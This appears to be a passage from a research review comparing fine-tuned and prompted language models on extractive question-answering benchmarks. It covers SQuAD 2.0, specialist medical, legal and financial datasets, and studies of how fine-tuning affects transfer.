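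A later result suggests that Llama 3.1 70B's exact match was low mostly because of the form of its replies. In *SAGE-QA*, Sekharan, Umapathy and Phadke (2026) ran Llama 3.3 70B, a newer model of the same size, on 10,000 of the same development questions. They forced every reply into a fixed structure with one field for the answer, which left no room for polite phrases or markers. Exact match on answerable questions was 71.7, more than double the 32.6 that Llama 3.1 scored in 2024. The model version and the prompt also changed, but Llama's reading is unlikely to have improved that much between two releases of the same size.

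A formatting error can greatly lower a model's score. Hou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive On-Policy Distillation via Dual-Branch Supervision*, trained small language models to imitate larger ones and tested them on SQuAD 2.0 with a required reply format. A Llama 3.2 3B model trained with one of the methods had an F1 of only 4.0 because it began its replies with the wrong characters, and the scoring program rejected nearly all of them. When the team ignored the formatting error, the same replies had an F1 of 41.3.

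### Scoring answers by their meaning

One SQuAD 2.0 question is about a passage on the travelling salesman problem, which is to find a short route through a set of places. All three reference answers describe a round trip through the sites in Milan, and two add the 10 km limit. Sekharan and colleagues point out that "finding a round trip of at most 10 km visiting every site in Milan" is equally correct, but it scores 0 on exact match and 0.57 on F1.

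To find out how many non-matching answers were actually wrong, they had another language model, OpenAI's gpt-6-luna, grade each one from 0 to 1. They did this for two prompted models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. In one test, the grader received only the reference answers and the model's answer, and judged whether they meant the same thing. In the other, it received the passage, the question and the model's answer, but not the references, and judged whether the passage fully supported the answer. Grades of 0.95 or more counted as acceptance. Answers that matched a reference, and correct abstentions, got full marks without grading.

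| | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match, all 10,000 questions | 85.2 | 86.7 |
| Score after comparing meanings with the references | 92.8 | 91.7 |
| Score after checking answers against the passage | 98.0 | 98.0 |
| Answers to answerable questions that matched no reference | 888 | 599 |
| Of these, accepted as equal in meaning to a reference | 35.5% | 41.2% |
| Of these, accepted as supported by the passage | 95.3% | 94.0% |

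Gemini led by 1.5 points on exact match, but Claude led by 1.1 points when the grader compared meanings. Claude's answers differed in form from the references more often, so it lost more points on exact match. When the grader checked answers against the passage, the two models scored the same.

The two tests give different results for most of the non-matching answers. The grader accepted 536 of Claude's 888 when it checked them against the passage but not when it checked them against the references. Most of those answers left out a detail that the reference included, or added one. Whether that is an error depends on what the user needs. A lawyer looking for a filing deadline may want the condition attached to it, while someone checking a date of birth will not care about an extra word. Sekharan and colleagues did not compare the grader's decisions with human judgments, so its acceptance rate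 of about 95% may be too high.

Scoring answers by meaning might have closed the gap between RoBERTa and Llama 3.1 70B in the 2024 comparison. As a rough estimate, if both models' partly matching answers had an average F1 of 0.6, Llama would have given such answers to 55% of the answerable questions and RoBERTa to 8%. If all of those answers were correct, Llama would have answered 88% of the answerable questions correctly and RoBERTa 85%. Including the unanswerable questions, both models would be right about 84 or 85% of the time. Counting every partly matching answer as correct favors Llama, since some of them are wrong, but even a less generous assumption would shrink the 9-point gap in F1 considerably.

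### The five other datasets

Fischer and colleagues expected the fine-tuned models to lose more performance on new data than Llama 3.1 70B, since only the fine-tuned models had adapted to SQuAD 2.0. On three of the five datasets, Llama beat all three fine-tuned models on both exact match and F1. RoBERTa was the best fine-tuned model on four of the five. The scores appear only in charts, and the paper's text does not name the datasets or give the size of the leads.

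Llama's lead on exact match is more surprising, because RoBERTa had been almost 23 points ahead on that measure on SQuAD 2.0 (80.0 against 57.1), and Llama's wordy replies should have lowered its score on the new data too. Either RoBERTa's scores fell a long way on the new data, or the reference answers there better matched Llama's style. The result is consistent with the 2022 tie between the best fine-tuned and the best few-shot models.

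However, a lead on three of five datasets is close to an even split, and the comparison used only 1,000 questions from each. For a model that gets about half of its answers right, the margin of error on exact match is roughly 3 points, so a narrow lead on one or two datasets could have come from the choice of questions.

Several features of the design make the result hard to generalise.

- Llama 3.1 70B was the only language model that the team tested on the other datasets. The result cannot show whether prompted models in general transfer better, or whether this one does. Llama 3.1 8B, which did best among the prompted models on answerable questions, might have done better still on datasets where most questions have answers.
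- The fine-tuned models were small. Llama 3.1 70B has more than 500 times as many parameters as RoBERTa, so the comparison changes the size of the model along with the method.
- Stronger fine-tuned models existed. Fischer and colleagues used the base-size version of RoBERTa, and its F1 of 82.4 is about 7 points below the 89.8 that RoBERTa's developers had reported on the SQuAD 2.0 test set in 2019. In the 2022 comparison, fine-tuned models with higher SQuAD scores also did better on new data, so a stronger one might have won on more of the five datasets.
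- The team set the abstention thresholds of the fine-tuned models using the same SQuAD 2.0 questions on which it then scored them. The paper does not explain whether the models kept these thresholds on the other datasets. If they did, and those datasets had few unanswerable questions, the fine-tuned models would have lost marks by abstaining too often.

Larger models and better thresholds would have helped the fine-tuned side of this experiment, while a fixed reply format would have helped Llama. The experiment shows that in 2024 an unadapted language model could compete with the kind of small fine-tuned model that many people download and use. It doesn't show which method is better when developers have done their best with both.

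### How much depends on the prompt

The 2024 test was one-shot, and a zero-shot test might have given quite different scores. *FIN-bench-v2* (2025), a set of tests for Finnish, reports language models' scores on a Finnish version of SQuAD with and without a worked example. Without an example, Google's Gemma 3 27B had an F1 of 0.29 and Meta's Llama 4 Scout had 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1. With one example, both rose to about 0.59, but the F1 of Llama Poro 2 70B, a model made for Finnish, fell from 0.31 to 0.16.

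The wording of the instructions also matters, especially for unanswerable questions. Hou and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B on the same 11,873 questions as Fischer and colleagues. They instructed the model to answer from the passage and to abstain if the passage did not support an answer, and they included a section for reasoning in the reply format. The model got an F1 of 71.8, against 47.2 in the 2024 study. Sekharan and colleagues used a different prompt with the slightly older Llama 3 8B. Because all three studies used SQuAD 2.0 development questions, their results can be split into answerable and unanswerable questions in the same way. For Hou and colleagues, the exact match on answerable questions can be calculated from the overall score and the abstention rate.

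| Study | Model | Exact match, answerable | Correct abstentions, unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fischer and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | 68.4 | 13.7 |
| Sekharan and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | 64.8 | 48.9 |
| Hou and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | 64.6 | 69.5 |

The scores on answerable questions are within 4 points of each other, while the abstention rates range from 14% to 70%. An 8-billion-parameter Llama finds answers in SQuAD passages about equally well whatever the prompt, but how often it abstains when there is no answer depends mostly on the prompt, or on something else in the set-up such as the room to reason. The low abstention rate from 2024 is therefore a poor measure of what the model can do. Fischer and colleagues attributed the language models' weakness on unanswerable questions to their tendency to invent answers. This model has that tendency, but a different prompt removed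 most of it.

Not every model responds in this way. Llama 3.2 1B abstained correctly on 1.3% of the unanswerable questions in the 2024 study and on only 8.5% in the test by Hou and colleagues. Its F1 was lower in the Hou test, at 21.2 compared with 28.3 in the 2024 study. Very small models may be unable to judge whether a passage answers a question, whatever the prompt.

Prompted models might also answer from what they learned in training and ignore the passage. Small models can seldom do this on SQuAD. In *Natural Context Drift Undermines the Natural Language Understanding of Large Language Models* (2025), four versions of the open model OLMo answered only 2 to 6% of SQuAD 1.1 questions correctly without the passage.

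### Prompted and fine-tuned models on SQuAD 2.0 in 2026

Prompted models have improved quickly on SQuAD 2.0. Sekharan and colleagues cite a 2023 test where OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo scored 18.1 on exact match. In their own test, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 85.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 86.7, while the RoBERTa model from the 2024 comparison scored 80.0. People score 86.8 on the SQuAD 2.0 test set.

They also used LoRA or a variant of it to fine-tune three open-weight models on 87,000 SQuAD 2.0 training questions, half of them unanswerable. The table uses only exact match because F1 in this study is based on counts of right and wrong questions instead of shared words, so it is not comparable with the F1 scores elsewhere.

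| Model | Exact match, all questions | Exact match, answerable | Correct abstentions, unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, prompted | 85.2 | 78.9 | 91.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, prompted | 86.7 | 84.6 | 88.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, prompted | 71.4 | 71.7 | 71.1 |
| gpt-oss-20b, prompted | 66.3 | 72.3 | 60.2 |
| Llama 3 8B, prompted | 56.9 | 64.8 | 48.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, fine-tuned | 94.2 | 93.9 | 94.6 |
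| Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned | 90.9 | 93.8 | 88.1 |
| gpt-oss-20b, fine-tuned | 87.5 | 80.9 | 94.0 |

The best prompted models now beat a small fine-tuned encoder on the dataset it was fine-tuned on, even on exact match. But a language model fine-tuned on SQuAD 2.0 still beats a stronger language model that is only prompted. Fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B scored 7.6 points higher than prompted Gemini 3.1 Pro, and even fine-tuned Llama 3 8B scored higher than Gemini.

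Part of this lead probably comes from learning where SQuAD's annotators tend to start and end an answer. The fine-tuned Llama models matched a reference on 94% of the answerable questions, while people agreed with each other on only 77% in the original SQuAD test. A model that matches the references more often than a careful person does has learned something about the annotators as well as about reading. That knowledge raises its SQuAD score but would help little on a dataset whose annotators had other habits. Sekharan and colleagues did not test the fine-tuned models on other datasets or apply their meaning-based grading to them, so the size of this effect is unknown.

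The prompt was also fitted to SQuAD, although the prompted models' weights never changed. In a pilot test, the team compared several human-written and machine-optimised prompts and kept the one with the best SQuAD score.

Fine-tuning helped gpt-oss-20b mostly by teaching it to abstain. Of its 21-point gain, 17 points came from unanswerable questions. For the two Llama models, the gain came more evenly from abstaining correctly and matching the reference answers.

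A smaller model can learn from a larger one when to abstain. Hou and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B to imitate Llama 3.1 8B on SQuAD 2.0 questions, while steering it away from the preferences of the weaker Llama 3.2 1B. The 3B model's rate of correct abstention rose from 46.2% to 73.0%, and its overall F1 rose from 60.8 to 73.2, slightly above the larger model's 71.8. The overall gain came from better abstention, since F1 on answerable questions, calculated from these figures, fell by about 2 points.

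### Questions that SQuAD 2.0 wrongly marks as unanswerable

Claude Opus 4.6 answered 426 of the 5,010 unanswerable questions, or 8.5%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 564, or 11.3%. When Sekharan and colleagues had the grader check these answers against the passages, it accepted about 90% of Claude's and 92% of Gemini's as fully supported.

The 2018 hand check found that 7 of 100 questions labelled unanswerable had an answer. The grader accepted Claude's answers to 385 questions, or 7.7% of all those with that label. The similar rates suggest that many of Claude's apparent errors are correct answers to mislabelled questions. This evidence is weak, since a sample of 100 could easily be off by 5 percentage points, and a lenient grader would produce the same pattern.

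If the 7% estimate is about right, the top scores on SQuAD 2.0's unanswerable questions are hard to interpret. The fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B abstained on 94.6% of them, so it probably abstained on some that have an answer. It may have learned this from the training set, where crowdworkers wrote unanswerable questions in the same way and presumably made the same mistakes. A model can score lower on these questions by reading more accurately than the annotators did.

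### Abstaining on other reading tests

A model that often abstains on SQuAD 2.0 may not do so on other datasets. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) reports results for newer models on RACE, a set of English exams, and QuALITY, which has multiple-choice questions on long texts. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash answered 96% of the questions correctly on RACE in its usual form, and Alibaba's Qwen3-32B answered 92%.

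The researchers made the test harder by merging the options of several questions into one list, so a model had to pick each answer from 16 candidates instead of four. Gemini 3.8 Flash fell only to 93%, but Qwen3-32B fell to 80% and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b fell from 88% to 68%. In another version, they removed some right answers from the list, and the model had to decline the questions whose answers were missing.

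Gemini 3.8 Flash did best at this, but still answered 21% of the unanswerable questions on RACE and 17% on QuALITY. The Qwen models answered 90% to 100% of them on every dataset in the study, including several that do not test reading. A list of plausible candidates may make a model more likely to answer than a plain passage would, so these rates and the SQuAD 2.0 rates measure somewhat different skills. Anyone who needs a model to recognise missing answers in a particular kind of document would have to test it on that kind of document.

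## Questions on medical and legal documents

Most of the datasets so far draw on encyclopedias, news or the web, but many people who want answers from documents work with contracts, research papers or technical manuals. These texts have their own vocabulary and run to many pages, and the answer is often a whole clause. *Exploring Language Model Generalization in Low-Resource Extractive QA* (Sengupta, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested how well language models do extractive question answering in such fields without training in them. It grew out of a two-page pilot study, *Can You Answer This?* (Sengupta, Ghosh and colleagues, 2023), which used SQuAD and one technical-support dataset to examine two possible causes of failure, long answers and ambiguous terms.

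### The datasets and the models

| Dataset | Passages | Average passage (characters) | Average answer (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 1.1 | Wikipedia paragraphs | 779 | 19 |
| DuoRC | Film plots | 3,763 | 14 |
| COVID-QA | Research articles on COVID-19 | 32,082 | 93 |
| CUAD | Commercial contracts | 46,848 | 120 |
| TechQA | Technical support documents | 92,630 | 157 |

BERT, RoBERTa, BiDAF and QANet, a convolutional network, had learned question answering from SQuAD and got no further training. Falcon, Platypus, Gemma and Mistral, open language models from 2023 and 2024, were only prompted. For the specialist datasets, models with extra training on text from the field were also prompted, such as MedAlpaca for medicine and AdaptLLM for law.

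The prompt contained only the passage, the question, and the word "Answer:", with no request to be brief or to quote. The team had first tried each model's recommended format, but some models, such as Gemma, answered inconsistently. Prompted models had the advantage of facing only answerable questions, and of working with long documents that the team had cut down to pieces that always contained the answer.

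The table gives F1 scores. On COVID-QA, the team ran BioMistral, a medical version of Mistral, instead of Mistral itself.

| Model | Preparation | SQuAD | DuoRC | COVID-QA | CUAD | TechQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | Fine-tuned on SQuAD | 90.0 | 74.4 | 40.2 | 7.7 | 5.9 |
| BERT | Fine-tuned on SQuAD | 88.3 | 69.3 | 42.1 | 15.0 | 9.2 |
| BiDAF | Trained on SQuAD | 76.0 | 56.5 | 38.3 | 16.8 | 14.6 |
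| QANet | Trained on SQuAD | 36.8 | 27.6 | 5.8 | 7.0 | 7.7 |
| Platypus | Prompted | 40.1 | 30.0 | 34.3 | 5.6 | 6.9 |
| Falcon | Prompted | 28.4 | 22.9 | 32.2 | 8.6 | 9.3 |
| Mistral | Prompted | 22.3 | 30.0 | 32.9 | 11.6 | 8.8 |
| Gemma | Prompted | 17.5 | 10.6 | 18.0 | 1.5 | 5.1 |
| MedAlpaca | Prompted | | | 39.6 | | |
| AdaptLLM | Prompted | | | | 7.4 | |

SQuAD training carried over well to film plots, partly to medical articles, and hardly at all to contracts and support documents. The medical result is better than it looks, because the medical dataset, COVID-QA, is hard even for models trained on it. In the pilot study, SciBERT, a BERT model pretrained on scientific papers, reached an F1 of only about 54 after fine-tuning on COVID-QA.

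The prompted models' scores are much weaker evidence about transfer, since they were already low on SQuAD. With a prompt that asked for a short quotation, Llama 3.1 8B got an F1 of 80.8 on answerable SQuAD 2.0 questions in the 2024 comparison, twice Platypus's score here. Llama 3.1 is a newer model, but Platypus's bare prompt probably explains much of the difference. Only 29% of Platypus's SQuAD answers and about 1% of Mistral's appeared word for word in the passage.

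BERT had a higher F1 score than every prompted model on CUAD, and only Falcon beat it on TechQA, by less than 0.1 points. Some prompted models beat RoBERTa. These results only partly support Sengupta and colleagues' conclusion that prompted models beat encoders on both datasets.

### Long answers

The team's first explanation is that models trained on SQuAD have learned to give short answers. BERT's answers averaged 18 characters on SQuAD, almost exactly the length of the reference answers. They averaged 34 characters on CUAD, where the reference answers averaged 120, and 18 on TechQA, where the reference answers averaged 157.

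A model trained to give short answers can score badly on contract questions even when its answer is acceptable. *ContractEval* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) quotes this question from CUAD: "What is the renewal term after the initial term expires?" The reference answer is a 17-word sentence saying that the agreement renews automatically for consecutive periods of two years. A model trained on SQuAD might answer "two (2) years", which a lawyer would probably accept, but its exact match score is 0. All three words occur in the reference, so precision is 1, but the reference has 16 words once "the" is removed, so recall is 3/16 and F1 is 0.32. ContractEval's own scoring counts an answer as correct if it covers the whole labelled clause, so "two (2) years" would be marked wrong, while a full page containing the clause would be marked correct.

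Short answers cannot explain the whole loss on contracts. If every BERT answer on CUAD had been a 34-character piece of a 120-character reference, precision would have been 1, recall about 0.28 and F1 about 44. BERT scored 15, so it must often have picked the wrong part of the contract. The same calculation for COVID-QA gives 47, close to BERT's actual 42, so short answers could account for most of the loss there. Both calculations are rough because they assume every answer has the average length.

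BiDAF's answers on CUAD were too long, averaging 5,261 characters. An answer of that length could get an F1 of at most about 4, even if it contained the whole reference answer. Sengupta and colleagues attribute BiDAF's good F1 on contracts and support documents to its long answers, but most of its score must have come from shorter ones.

On TechQA, BiDAF also led BERT by much more in the pilot (39.5 to 6.4) than in the 2025 study (14.6 to 9.2). The two results are consistent if the pilot used all 310 TechQA questions and the later study used only the 160 that have answers. BiDAF's pilot score would then be (160 × 14.56 + 99 × 100) / 310 = 39.5 if it gave no answer to 99 of the 150 unanswerable questions, and BERT's would be 6.4 if it gave no answer to five. Most of BiDAF's apparent strength in the pilot therefore seems to have been credit for abstaining.

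### Words with a specialist sense

In a contract, a "party" is a signatory, and in most other text it is a celebration. The team suspected that models confuse such senses. For each specialist dataset they chose five ambiguous terms and collected ten passages for each sense, taking the everyday uses from an online dictionary. They ran the passages through each model without training it and compared the vectors it produced for the word. Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. A model that separates the senses should give high values within a sense and low values across senses. These are the averages for "party":

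| Model | Two contract uses | Two celebration uses | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.34 |
| Platypus | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.40 |
| Mistral | 0.41 | 0.55 | 0.17 |
| Falcon | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

BERT and Mistral clearly separate the two senses of a word, while Falcon's vectors are nearly the same everywhere. RoBERTa's vectors are also very similar across senses. The similarity between "Java" the software and "Java" the coffee is 0.84 for RoBERTa and 0.48 for BERT. Sengupta and colleagues link this to preprocessing. RoBERTa and Falcon split text into tokens with a method that works on raw bytes, while Platypus, Mistral and Gemma use SentencePiece.

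The evidence for that link is weak. Gemma uses SentencePiece but barely separated the two senses of "Java" (0.80 and 0.83 within a sense, 0.79 across). A model can also keep all its vectors close together and still distinguish senses through small differences, and the pilot study raised this possibility for RoBERTa. The experiment also did not test whether a model that mixes up senses answers more questions wrongly. Falcon, which separated the senses worst, had the best TechQA score of the prompted models.

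### Larger models and other preprocessing

To test whether size helps, the team fine-tuned BERT models of different depths and widths on SQuAD. Scores on SQuAD and DuoRC rose with size, but scores on the specialist datasets often did not. Going from 8 to 10 layers raised F1 on SQuAD from 88.4 to 88.7 and lowered it on COVID-QA from 38.0 to 35.5. Going from 12 to 24 layers, with a wider network, raised F1 on SQuAD from 88.2 to 90.6 and lowered it on CUAD from 4.6 to 3.6. The CUAD scores are lower than in the main table, probably because this test included the roughly 70% of questions for which the contract has no relevant clause.

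These differences are small, and the team varied only BERT. The experiment gives some reason not to choose an encoder for contracts by its SQuAD score, but it provides little evidence about language models hundreds of times larger.

The team also compared two ways of pretraining BERT, hiding whole words or hiding pieces of words, and recommended whole words for new fields. Their results are mixed. With the large BERT that preserves capital letters, hiding whole words raised F1 on DuoRC from 67.5 to 70.5 and on TechQA from 7.1 to 7.6, but lowered it on the medical dataset COVID-QA from 40.3 to 37.7 and on the legal dataset CUAD from 4.8 to 1.7. For medical and legal text, these results favor hiding pieces of words.

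### Measuring how far the datasets are from SQuAD

The last group of experiments measured the distance between SQuAD and the other datasets. One measure is twice the F1 of a model trained on SQuAD divided by the F1 of a model trained on the target dataset. By this measure, DuoRC is the most similar to SQuAD, followed by COVID-QA, TechQA and CUAD. Since the measure is calculated from transfer scores, it cannot explain them.

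A second measure, which avoids this problem, represents each dataset by the BERT weights that matter most in learning it and compares the results. Similarity to SQuAD was 0.86 for DuoRC, 0.77 for COVID-QA, 0.64 for TechQA and 0.63 for CUAD, which is roughly the order of BERT's scores. Most of the divergence was in the last two of BERT's 12 layers, and the team took this to be the cause of the poor transfer. But similarity in the final layer was almost zero for all four datasets, including DuoRC, where BERT did well.

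Finally, the team measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts a text less well. Across the five datasets, higher perplexity went with lower F1. The correlation was −0.90 for Platypus, −0.77 for Falcon, −0.48 for RoBERTa and −0.17 for BERT. With only five points, a correlation must be stronger than about 0.88 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, so only Platypus's is.

### Fine-tuned and prompted models since 2025

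Prompted models have since come close to fine-tuned ones on financial and legal passages, though models trained on examples from the field usually still do better. In the medical comparison below, which used open models, the gap is still wide. None of these studies includes a model fine-tuned only on SQuAD, so they compare prompting with specialist training.

The most direct evidence on finance comes from FinCausal, a yearly competition with English and Spanish questions about causes and effects in company reports. *Exploring the Effectiveness of Multilingual and Generative Large Language Models* (Al-Laith, 2025) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with fine-tuned encoders. *Addressing Hallucination in Causal Q&A* (Niess, Razouk and colleagues, 2025) reports on fine-tuned versions of both BERT and Llama 3.1. The table gives exact-match scores on the 2025 questions, about 500 in each language.

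| Study | Model | English | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Al-Laith | GPT-4o, zero-shot | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Al-Laith | GPT-4o, eight examples | 51.5 | 48.7 |
| Al-Laith | XLM-RoBERTa-Large, fine-tuned | 76.2 | 80.8 |
| Niess and colleagues | Multilingual BERT, fine-tuned | 67.3 | 69.7 |
| Niess and colleagues | Llama 3.1 70B, fine-tuned | 84.4 | 86.0 |

GPT-4o's score of 0.2 is mostly due to the form of its answers. On a measure of similarity in meaning, its English answers scored 0.77 out of 1 zero-shot and 0.94 with eight examples, close to XLM-RoBERTa-Large's 0.96.

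In 2026 the organisers replaced string comparison with a language model that grades answers from 1 to 5, and prompted models overtook the encoder. *Causal Connections* (Gautam, Hamotskyi and Hänig, 2026) reports English scores of 3.98 for a fine-tuned BERT and 4.76 for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 with prompting alone. GPT-4.1 mini, a smaller model, scored 4.81 after fine-tuning on about 2,000 examples in each language. The questions also changed, so the new grading method may not explain the whole reversal.

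Prompted models do far better on contracts than the 2024 results suggest, though the scoring differs. GPT-4.1 mini had the highest F1 of the 19 prompted models in ContractEval, at 0.64 out of 1. It scored about 0.9 on clauses naming the governing law and close to zero on rarer ones, such as uncapped liability. Llama 3.1 8B wrongly reported no relevant clause in 21% of cases, compared with 1% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

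Lincoln, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Good Clauses*, compared Olava Extract, a model trained on contracts, with five prompted models. Olava Extract filled in 26 fields for each of 24 contracts and got an F1 of 0.842, against 0.820 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.817 for Claude Opus 4.6. The lead is small for a test set of 508 labelled items, and the researchers work for the company that makes Olava Extract. The training contracts came from the same public archive as the test contracts, so the comparison favours the trained model.

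The largest gap between fine-tuned and prompted models is in medicine, on a task related to question answering. *Fine-Grained Japanese Clinical Named Entity Recognition* (2026) compares models at marking medical terms in clinical text. Two fine-tuned BERT models had an F1 of about 0.84, while the best zero-shot language model, MedGemma-27B, had 0.34. After fine-tuning, all eight language models with at least 13 billion parameters beat both BERT models. For questions on clinical notes, *Toward Human Centered Interactive Clinical Question Answering System* (2025) reports an exact match score of 59 for prompted GPT-4o, but doesn't include a fine-tuned model for comparison.

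Niess and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B only on English financial questions. It scored an exact match of 58.5 on Spanish financial questions, compared with 85.8 for a copy trained on Spanish. Multilingual BERT, trained the same two ways, scored 49.5 and 70.9. Llama, the larger model, scored higher in both cases, but training on English instead of Spanish lowered its score by 27.3 points, compared with 21.4 for BERT.

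A change of subject can hurt a model's performance less than a change of language. In *Do We Need Bigger Models for Science?* (2026), Llama models fine-tuned mainly on computer science and physics papers answered biomedical questions better than their untuned versions when given retrieved passages. Without passages, the untuned models did slightly better. This suggests that fine-tuning made the models better at using a text but somewhat worse at recalling what they had learned before.

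## What fine-tuning does to a large language model's transfer

Most studies compare a small fine-tuned model with a large prompted one, so they mix the effect of fine-tuning with the effect of model size. A cleaner test is to fine-tune a copy of one language model on one dataset and run both the copy and the original on other datasets, so that any difference between them comes from the fine-tuning.

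### Llama 2 on five tasks

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) ran this test on Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta, in *Unveiling the Generalization Power of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*. Two of their five tasks were generation tasks, in which the model summarised an article or wrote a question. The other three were classification tasks, in which it judged whether a review is positive, whether two sentences mean the same thing, or whether one sentence implies another. For each task they fine-tuned separate copies of the model on 2,000, 4,000 or 6,000 examples from one dataset, then tested them on similar and dissimilar datasets with up to seven worked examples in the prompt.

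On data similar to the training set, the fine-tuned copies usually beat the original model, even when only the original had worked examples in its prompt. On dissimilar data, the copies matched the original at classifying reviews and consistently beat it on the other two classification tasks. In generation, they did worse than the original on all four dissimilar datasets, however many worked examples the prompt contained. On three of the four, a larger training set did not help.

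Two of those four, TweetQA and SciQ, are question-answering datasets, but the team used them in reverse, giving the model a passage and an answer and having it write the question. For a sentence about archaea living everywhere on Earth and the answer "everywhere", it should write "Where do archaea live?" The copies had been trained on Social IQa, which has questions about everyday social situations, such as "What will happen to Kai?" The result is therefore only indirect evidence about question answering.

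The scoring probably explains part of the contrast between generation and classification tasks. For generation, the team used ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that the output and the reference share in the same order. A copy of the model fine-tuned on one-sentence summaries of BBC articles will lose marks on CNN and Daily Mail articles, whose reference summaries have several sentences, even if its one sentence is accurate. For classification, the team took whichever allowed label the model gave the highest probability, so a copy could not lose marks by answering in the wrong form.

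Yang and colleagues also put one or two worked examples before every training input. On the generation tasks, scores on the training dataset stayed about the same and scores on dissimilar datasets improved. When the task was to write a paper's title from its abstract, a model trained this way beat the original model. On SciQ, this method did better than ordinary fine-tuning but worse than the original model. On the classification tasks, the worked examples made fine-tuning less effective, perhaps because the model could copy a label from an example and ignore the input.

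The team suggested that worked examples help because the model then needs to change less during fine-tuning. The weights of the models trained with examples moved about 7% less from their original values on Social IQa and about 20% less on the summaries. This fits the explanation but does not show that the smaller change caused the better scores.

### Mistral on three reading datasets

Gupta, Nandwani and colleagues at IBM (2024) tested transfer in reading comprehension more directly in *Selective Self-Rehearsal*. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct with LoRA on either Natural Questions, with unanswerable questions added, or MultiDoc2Dial, a set of conversations about documents such as advice on registering a car. They then tested each fine-tuned model on the other dataset and on MuSiQue, whose questions combine facts from several paragraphs.

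Their score gives 1 for a correct abstention and 0 for abstaining on an answerable question or answering an unanswerable one. Answers to answerable questions are scored by recall. A second language model classified each reply as an abstention or an answer, and its labels matched the researchers' on 96% of 175 replies.

The last row of the table is the score of a program that always abstains, calculated from the size of the test sets. The rows marked "own answers" are for a remedy described later.

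| Version of Mistral-7B-Instruct | MuSiQue | Natural Questions | MultiDoc2Dial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, prompted | 61.7 | 49.3 | 41.6 |
| Fine-tuned on Natural Questions | 45.5 | 71.2 | 37.9 |
| Fine-tuned on MultiDoc2Dial | 48.8 | 61.2 | 60.2 |
| Fine-tuned on Natural Questions, own answers | 62.3 | 74.7 | 45.0 |
| Fine-tuned on MultiDoc2Dial, own answers | 65.3 | 63.1 | 65.6 |
| Always abstaining | 40.3 | 68.9 | 39.0 |

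Ordinary fine-tuning raised the score on the training dataset by about 20 points but lowered it on unfamiliar datasets in three cases out of four. The exception was the copy trained on MultiDoc2Dial, which gained 12 points on Natural Questions. That gain came from abstaining, which is correct for the 69% of Natural Questions test questions that are unanswerable. When the copy answered an answerable question, its recall was 68.3, compared with 78.4 for the original model.

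Longer answers tend to score higher on recall because they are more likely to contain the reference's words. The copy trained on Natural Questions had learned to reply with short phrases, and its recall was lower than the original model's even on Natural Questions. Some of its losses on other datasets may therefore come from brevity. But two human judges also rated answers to 50 MuSiQue questions from 0 to 4, and gave the original an average of 2.47 and the copy trained on MultiDoc2Dial 1.83.

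One MuSiQue question, which asks in which county the politician Larkin I. Smith was born, shows this kind of error. One paragraph gives his birthplace as Poplarville, and another places Poplarville in Pearl River County. The original model answered with the county. The copy trained on MultiDoc2Dial wrote a full sentence in the right style, but it answered "Poplarville, Mississippi" and missed the second step of finding the county.

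These losses seem to contradict the SQuAD experiment by Zhou and colleagues, where fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on SQuAD raised its F1 by at least 17 points on all four SQuADShifts sets. One difference is that the SQuADShifts questions follow SQuAD's procedure, so a model that has learned SQuAD's answer style gets credit for it on the new text, while MuSiQue requires a skill that the IBM training sets rarely exercised. The experiments also used different measures, and F1 penalises extra words that recall ignores. Fine-tuning on one dataset can therefore look helpful or harmful on others, depending on how similar their answers are and how the researchers score them.

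Newer models show similarly mixed results on a related task. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) describes Qwen3 models fine-tuned on 5,000 pairs of examples to detect false statements in text. They improved substantially on Chinese texts from another source but got worse on English texts and on records of AI agents' actions. More training data does not reliably help either. *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge* (2025) reports that the accuracy of Llama 3 models generally declined once the training set exceeded 240 examples, although that study tested the models' knowledge rather than their ability to read a passage. In the 2022 comparison, effective robustness also fell as the training sample grew.

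### Learning the format of one dataset

One explanation for these losses is that a model quickly learns the format of the answers in its training data and then uses that format for everything. Wang, Si and colleagues (2022) called this format specialization in *Two-stage LLM Fine-tuning with Less Specialization and More Generalization*. They fine-tuned mT5 XXL, a Google model with 13 billion parameters, on RTE, a dataset where the model must answer "True" or "False" to say whether one sentence follows from another.

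During training, the team repeatedly tested the model on trivia questions, each with a worked example and no passage. After 300 training steps, 90% of its answers were "True" or "False". After 500 steps, it also gave one of those two answers over 99% of the time when asked to translate from English to German.

They then tested whether the model learns the format before it learns the task. They made a second version of RTE with randomly shuffled labels, so the model could learn only that the answer is "True" or "False". At each stage they compared the gradients, the directions in which training would change the weights, on the real and shuffled data. At the start the two gradients pointed almost the same way, with a cosine similarity close to 1. After 400 steps the similarity had dropped to around 0.2. The first few hundred steps therefore mostly taught the model the form of the answers.

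This led the team to train in two stages. First, they freeze the model and train only a soft prompt, a short series of vectors placed in front of the input. They expected the soft prompt to learn the format first and to be too small to learn every skill the task needs. It still learned most of the task, reaching an accuracy of 91.3 on RTE by itself, against 92.1 for ordinary fine-tuning. Then they freeze the soft prompt and fine-tune the model with the prompt attached. For other tasks, they remove the prompt, which also removes most of what the system has learned about the format.

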